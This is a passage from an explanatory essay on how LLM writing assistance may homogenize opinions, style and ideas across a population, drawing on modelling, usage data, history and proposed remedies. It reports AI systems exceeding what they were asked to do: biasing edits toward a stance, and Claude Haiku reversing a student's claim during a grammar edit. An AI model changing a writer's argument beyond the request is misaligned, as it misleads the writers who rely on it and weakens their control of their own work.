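Part of the bias may be a general tendency towards positive wording. In a set of old Twitter posts, Gemma 3 12B made texts more favourable on every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. An LLM that tends to write upbeat prose would have this effect without favouring either party. But when the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the scores moved in the expected directions, so they seem to reflect stance to some extent. Human readers could check how closely the scores match the stance of the texts.

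To work out what small shifts like these could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard model of how people influence one another's opinions. In each round, a person's opinion is a mix of their original opinion, with a weight of *s* for stubbornness, and the opinions in other people's posts, with a weight of 1 − *s*. In the new version, an LLM edits the posts before anyone reads them. In the simplest case, it moves each one part of the way toward a fixed point ν:

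edited opinion = *m* × original opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

People read the edited posts, shift a little, and write new posts, which the LLM edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single edit multiplied by:

(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose opinion averages 0.5, ν is 0.8, *m* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.2. Editing everyone's posts once moves the posts' average by 0.03. After many rounds, people's opinions have moved by 0.086, almost three times as much. If stubbornness is 0.6, their opinions move by only 0.019, which is less than one edit moves the posts.

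The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using edits they had measured from Gemma. When 60% of users adopted the LLM, opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure comes from the setting most favourable to amplification of those they tried, and nobody has observed such amplification on a real platform. The simulation assumes that adopters publish every edit and that readers take edited posts at face value.

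An LLM can shift average opinion without making people more alike. If everyone in this model reads everyone else equally, the LLM adds the same amount to every person's opinion, and people remain as far apart as they would have been without it. But the same LLM can make separate communities more alike, even if they never read each other's posts. With the numbers from the first example, two such communities with average opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 move to 0.44 and 0.73, so the gap between them falls from 0.40 to 0.29.

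### Could a culture get stuck?

Opinions that have shifted can usually shift back. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback between people and LLMs could prevent this. They define "lock-in" as a state in which some ideas become and remain dominant while the alternatives fade or disappear.

Their explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a local mushroom is safe to eat, and its developer trains the next version on his conversations. If the new version later tells him the mushroom is safe, he may feel more certain, even though his own guess is still the only evidence.

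In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps gathering evidence but also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed from what people told it. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and *h* the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if:

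*n* × *a* × *h* > 1

Above this threshold, the recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it. With 100 people, weights that are both slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross it, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition.

This condition is easy to meet only if the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows. If the AI averaged 100 people's beliefs, *a* would be 0.01. Then *h* would have to be greater than 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Some people may do that on medical questions, but it seems much less likely on moral ones. The model also requires a true answer that people can gather evidence about, and many disagreements about values don't have one.

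Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, every copy consulted an "authority", another LLM that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme.

The copies had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and LLMs may change their minds differently from people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between LLM characters whose values were based on a survey of real people. Few characters changed their values during the conversations, but the simulated society still had a distorted mix of values, partly because the LLMs portrayed moderates poorly. Convergence among LLM characters may therefore come from the LLM rather than from the social process being simulated.

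The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site offering free access to ChatGPT's models. They measured how closely related the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on concepts about morality, politics or religion. Over time, these concepts became less diverse among people using GPT-4 but more diverse among people using GPT-3.5.

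The researchers also looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward each time. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell at those dates. Their measure covers only what people bring up, so it can't show whether their beliefs became more alike. For example, a user who asks ten questions about abortion law has narrow interests that week but could hold any view on abortion.

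Users' habits offer another explanation. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 people. They found that users quickly settle into ways of writing to a chatbot, which can change when a new version arrives. Messages could therefore become less varied after an update because people had found new requests that worked, even if their beliefs had not narrowed. Qiu and colleagues' analysis of individual users partly accounts for such habits, but the overall trends do not. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat's users with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warned that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average user.

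Lock-in also requires that changes in belief last. Most of the effect in the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues had faded within months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports more durable effects, so persistence may depend on the kind of belief or conversation.

Researchers have worried about a similar loop in social media, where feeds show people more of what they have already liked, which could trap them in echo chambers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic reviews have not settled whether this happens. Those feeds are personalised, so they might make people less alike, whereas a shared LLM would be more likely to make them more alike.

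### People who avoid AI's words

Some people now avoid words they associate with AI. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. By early 2026 it had fallen to 15% below the expected level in those podcasts, and it was 30% below in business podcasts. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than before.

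People probably use "delve" less partly because they are avoiding it, but OpenAI's newer models also use the word less and tend to remove it when they edit text. People who read a lot of LLM text may therefore have stopped saying "delve" because they were still picking up the models' word choices, as they were when they started saying it.

The two explanations are even harder to separate in writing. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) found that texts became more like LLM prose in early 2023 and then partly moved back. It attributes the reversal to writers avoiding a stigmatised style, but it inferred this from how predictable the texts were, and new LLMs could have had the same effect. According to Kosch and colleagues, Geng and Trotta had earlier found that several words typical of LLMs became much less common in early 2024, after people learned that LLMs favoured them, while use of "significant"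 kept rising.

People can avoid only the signs of AI writing that they know about. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study removed every use of "dive" and "endeavor" from their AI drafts but kept most of the other words associated with AI.

Avoiding words associated with AI can also make writing more alike. Some people used "delve" long before ChatGPT existed. If they stop so that nobody suspects them of using AI, a small difference between their writing and other people's disappears.

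### Rival LLMs and new words

Competition between LLMs would protect variety if the LLMs had different styles. Suppose the second writer in the earlier example switches to a rival LLM that mostly uses "however", with a style of (0.1, 0.9). That writer settles at (0.15, 0.85), while the first writer keeps the original LLM and stays at (0.85, 0.15). The gap between them is 0.70, larger than when neither used an LLM.

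Real competitors seem less different than that, since the model families Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar biases. But a company can give its product a different bias. The same researchers studied a feature on the social network X that explains posts using Grok, the LLM made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They gave it 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's comments were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a post's position when the post opposed abortion rights. Gemma's edits had moved posts on abortion toward support for abortion rights.

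Tsirtsis and colleagues traced the difference to one line in Grok's instructions, where X told it to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Rival companies could therefore offer LLMs with opposing values, which would keep opinions varied across a population. But if people chose LLMs whose values matched their own, each group might become more uniform and move further from the others.

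New words also add variety, but the model by Thejaswi and colleagues leaves them out because its list of words and phrases is fixed. Yakura and colleagues note that social media spreads new words. Events can also change vocabulary quickly, as when "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in their podcast data in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. Slang usually starts among people who want to sound different, and an LLM can't learn it until they have used it.

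How much variety a culture keeps depends on how fast it gains and loses variety. Suppose slang and other innovations add 2 units of variety a year, while people copying one another removes 5% of the existing variety. Variety settles at 40 units, where the 5% lost each year equals the 2 units gained. If LLMs raise the annual loss to 10%, variety settles at 20 units. Language would keep changing and gaining plenty of new slang, but people would differ half as much at any one time.

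So far, LLMs seem to have added words to people's speech without driving others out. Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT avoids had not become rarer in podcasts. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek found 20 of the words ChatGPT favours in the podcasts they studied. Of these, 14 became more common, but 6, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common.

### Print and schools

Technology has standardised language before. In 1490, the English printer William Caxton described a merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "egges". She called them "eyren" and thought he was speaking French. Printers had to choose one form for readers across the country, which helped to standardise written English. Schools later taught standard languages to nearly everyone. In France, many teachers punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan, and both languages declined.

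The gains were large, since people could read books from other regions and write to strangers without misunderstanding. Speech remained far more varied than writing, and people in different parts of England still have different accents and use different words. This suggests that LLMs could make formal prose much more uniform without changing conversation much. But the history of Breton and Occitan shows that an institution that reaches nearly everyone can displace whole languages within a few generations.

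Standardizing the English language did not make people's opinions alike. The printers who settled English spelling also published religious and political arguments that divided the country. A printer might have changed a writer's "eyren" to "egges", but would have had little reason to change the writer's argument. An LLM can change both the wording and the argument, in private letters as well as in books.

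## What keeps AI-assisted writing varied, and at what cost?

When asked to keep the writer's voice, an LLM changed personal stories less, but they still became more alike. Other remedies change writers' goals, how they receive help, or the model itself. A remedy may keep style varied while ideas or stance converge, so it matters which of these each experiment measured.

### Rewarding originality

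The two experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* tested whether people use AI differently when they have a reason to stand out. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote 100–125-word pitches for a digital camera. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with GPT-5-mini in a chat window. They also randomly assigned them either to compete for a few bonuses for originality or to earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality.

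Among people with AI, the reward for originality made the camera pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories were also more varied on most measures, but the differences weren't significant, perhaps because each group had only 50 people. Among people who wrote pitches alone, the reward significantly increased variety on three measures.

The bonus didn't fully offset the effect of AI. In 19 of 28 comparisons across the two experiments, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided texts written for the same kind of bonus. Text length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the word limits were strict.

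People who wanted to be original kept less of the AI's text. In the pitches, the AI supplied a median of 87% of three-word sequences when the bonus was for quality and 67% when it was for originality. Better prompting seems to have mattered less. Story writers competing on originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, but their stories were not proportionally more varied.

Stories by writers who kept little AI text were about as varied as stories written without AI. This doesn't prove that keeping less would help everyone, because these writers chose to keep little. One was a novelist who objected to using AI in creative writing and might have written a distinctive story anyway.

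Editing restored variety in wording more than in other qualities. The finished AI-assisted stories shared only slightly more phrases with each other than the unaided ones did, but their embeddings were still closer together. Everyone had up to five minutes to plan before the AI became available, so planning first doesn't fully prevent convergence either.

An LLM judge gave pitches slightly lower marks for technical quality when the bonus was for originality. But pitches with the same mark were still more varied under that bonus, so weaker writing can't explain all of the added variety. AI saved little time on the stories, which took an average of 18.6 minutes with it and 20.6 without.

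Only the originality bonus was a contest. The quality bonus judged pitches partly on how well they described the camera's features, which probably made them more alike. Offering a few prizes for quality would separate the effect of competition from the effect of rewarding originality.

The paper suggests that teachers could reward originality and personal voice when they mark essays. They would need to compare essays across the class, because an argument that an LLM gave to twenty students can look original to someone who reads only one of their essays. Stronger incentives may not be enough. Applicants to American colleges already have good reason to stand out, yet the paper cites research that found that their essays became more alike in surface features as LLM use rose. Competing to be original might also lead people to argue for opinions they don't hold, but neither experiment measured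 stance.

### Two assistants instead of one

Using several assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* with 247 people, who each had about five minutes to write an argumentative essay and another five for a creative one. One group had no AI, another received comments from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and a third had both models in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model focused on counterarguments and the other on logic and evidence.

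An LLM reduced each essay to three to five key points, and the researchers measured how similar these points were among essays on the same question:

| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in quality over no AI (five-point scale) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none (p = .033), while using two assistants made no detectable difference compared with using none (p = .95). But the direct comparison between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = .065), so it is too early to conclude that a second assistant protects variety. The differences are very small. The researchers also excluded 172 of the 419 people they recruited, which could have made the groups less comparable if having AI affected who passed the checks.

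If the benefit is real, it could come from having a second model or from giving the assistants different roles. Different companies' models often give similar answers, so the roles seem a more likely cause. Giving one model both roles would help settle this and cost less than using two.

More writers felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one, and writers found two less helpful, though the difference in essay quality wasn't significant. The experiment didn't measure style or stance. An assistant that keeps raising counterarguments could broaden a group's ideas while pushing everyone toward a cautious middle position.

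### Assistants that learn a writer's habits

Personalised assistants could protect style more directly. In the mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues, they preserved much of the variety that a shared LLM removed. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an email assistant that is partly personalised. It asks, for example, how close the writer is to the recipient, and lets the writer adjust the tone of each part of the email. It also saves the writer's corrections, such as "remove the pleasantries", for reuse.

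Sixteen people tried PersonaMail. They rated its first drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for drafts by Google's Gemini. Their first email with PersonaMail took longer to set up than one with Gemini, but later emails, which reused their preferences, took about 9 minutes instead of 15. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone used Gemini first and the later emails dealt with situations similar to the first. People also rated their own emails, which recipients might have judged differently.

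Yao and colleagues argue that saving people's preferences counters homogenization, but they didn't measure how similar different people's emails were. Personalization adds variety only if people's preferences differ. If everyone teaches the assistant to delete "I hope this message finds you well", their emails may improve but remain just as similar.

PersonaMail could make the content of emails more uniform. Writers considered an average of 10.9 factors when the tool offered a list, compared with 2.6 when they wrote their own prompts for Gemini. The list probably made the emails more thoughtful, but sharing it could also lead people to include the same apologies and reassurances.

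In the earlier experiment on psychological ownership, people took slightly more text from an AI that imitated their style. Such an AI could therefore preserve a writer's style but also make the writer more willing to accept its ideas and stance. To find out, researchers would need to measure style, ideas and stance in the same experiment.

### Smaller edits and comments

A tool that shows each edit separately lets writers accept corrections without accepting a full rewrite. Suppose an LLM's edits would together move every text halfway toward the same style. If writers accept 60% of the edits, and the accepted edits are typical of the whole set, the texts move only 30% of the way. The variance in style between texts then falls to 49% of its original value, compared with 25% if writers accept every edit.

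In practice, writers wouldn't choose edits at random. If they all reject the em dashes and accept everything else, their texts will still converge in ways they don't notice. Showing edits separately may do more to protect stance, because a deleted "perhaps" is easier to notice when it appears as its own change. But reviewing each edit takes time, and someone who faces forty small decisions may accept them all.

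An assistant can also comment on the text without changing it. The assistants in Kumar and colleagues' experiment worked much like this, offering suggestions of up to 50 words. Essay quality rose, but ideas still became slightly more alike with one assistant. Comments may therefore protect a writer's wording better than their ideas. They might also protect the writer's stance to some extent. In the biased autocomplete experiment, people's attitudes shifted less when they read a list of the AI's arguments than when they could insert its sentences into their essays.

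Questions leave more of the thinking to the writer than suggestions do. For the draft about the button shop, an assistant could ask, "What did people lose when the shop closed?" The writer might answer with the story of the single button, whereas a suggestion to mention local businesses would supply the answer. If every writer got the same question, their essays might still cover the same topic but could differ more in what they said about it.

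Comments and questions also leave more of the work to the writer. That may suit a student who is learning to write, but someone applying for a job in a second language may need the correct sentence.

### Making models more varied

Model developers could try to widen the range of answers that writers receive. Zhang and colleagues traced some of models' repetitiveness to raters' preference for typical text, and proposed asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the joke it produces most often, whereas asking for five jokes and their probabilities prompts it to give a range. In their tests of creative writing, this method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and they found no loss of factual accuracy.

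More varied answers from a model won't necessarily make people's writing more varied, because people choose among the answers. In the earlier example of three equally good phrasings, two writers who each received one at random from the base model would match 38% of the time. If a tool showed everyone all three and 80% of people preferred the same one, two writers would match at least 64% of the time. Giving each writer one random answer would therefore preserve more variety, but give them less choice.

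Training could also correct for raters' preference for typical text. In the earlier formula, that preference adds α log *p*(*y*) to an answer's reward. Suppose a developer subtracts γ log *p*(*y*) during training. The tuned model's probabilities become:

*p*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + (α − γ)/β) × exp(*q*(*y*) / β)

If γ equals α, the power is 1, and equally good answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. Raising γ above α makes the model more varied than its base model but increasingly risks lower quality. With a power of 0.5, an answer that was 500 times less likely than another of equal measured quality becomes only about 22 times less likely. The less likely answer could be a fresh metaphor or a mistake that the reward model failed to detect.

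Developers can also train a model by generating several answers to the same prompt and rewarding good ones that differ from the rest. The result depends on how they measure difference. If changing a lighthouse keeper's name from Elias to Tom counts as a difference, the model can earn the reward without inventing a new story. Measuring differences in meaning would make this harder.

These methods suit brainstorming better than editing. Random edits would keep a group's writing varied but take away each writer's voice. For editing, rewarding small changes that keep the writer's stance makes more sense. Röttger and colleagues' method for reducing exaggeration came closer to this, but writers then chose the AI's version less often.

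### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes how it wants its AI models to behave. It wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, which is relevant to a writer's voice and stance. For example, someone who asks for a grammar check shouldn't get a new thesis. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of homogenizing the world's diversity. These broad principles don't specify how much an edited essay may change.

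OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style and explained how a model should use conversations and memories to understand a person's preferences. Using them this way could help a model learn how someone likes to write, but a model can follow each person's wishes and still make different people's essays more alike.

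Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Anthropic said Claude might not always live up to the constitution's ideals, in an announcement that two employees reposted (Zac and Drake, in *Claude's new constitution*).

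OpenAI has started to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which is about an earlier version, describes collecting difficult prompts to test each principle. Testing answers one at a time could reveal whether a model changed a writer's argument, but it would miss different writers' work becoming more alike.

In Van Nuenen's experiment, conducted two months after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude made the stories more alike even when asked to keep the author's voice. This is some outside evidence, but it isn't a formal test of compliance, since the constitution sets no limit on such changes. Developers could run a more direct test by having every new model lightly edit the same few hundred drafts, then publishing how much more alike the drafts became in style, ideas and stance.

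### Wikipedia's rule on copyediting

In March 2026, the volunteers who run the English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using an LLM to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for light edits to an editor's own writing. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and support was overwhelming, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May.

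Wikipedia's exception for light edits seems to have narrowed within days. Adair quoted it on 23 March as allowing "refinements". By 27 March, the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits", which the editor has to review, and the LLM may not add content of its own.

The rule protects the content of articles more than their style. Wikipedia articles are meant to have a neutral, encyclopedic tone, so some uniformity of style is intended. Wikipedia is more concerned with whether the cited sources support each statement. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the longtime editor Sage Ross says that linking a claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

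Keeping LLM text out of Wikipedia could also help preserve variety elsewhere, because developers train models on its articles. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes volunteers' efforts to preserve the site's human-written core.

It is hard to separate copyediting from rewriting based on what the editor asked the LLM to do. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, Claude Haiku reversed a student's claim when asked for a grammar edit. Wikipedia's rule warns that LLMs can change a text so that its sources no longer support it.

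The exception therefore depends on how carefully people review the edits. In Röttger and colleagues' study of political writing, participants seldom changed the AI's paragraph. Wikipedia editors may be more careful, and other volunteers can compare the old and new versions of an article. But if a source says a drug "may reduce" pain and an LLM shortens this to "reduces", the change is easy to miss because the new sentence reads well.

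Detectors can't determine whether an edit was acceptable. According to Wiki Education, its detector flagged none of the student work it checked from before ChatGPT, but instructors still treat a flag as a reason to start a conversation. A detector might show that an LLM changed a sentence, but someone has to read the source to check whether the sentence is still true.

Editors could follow the rule more easily if they asked the LLM to list possible errors and then corrected the text themselves. This would take longer, and a bad suggestion could still mislead them, but no wording would change unless they typed the change.
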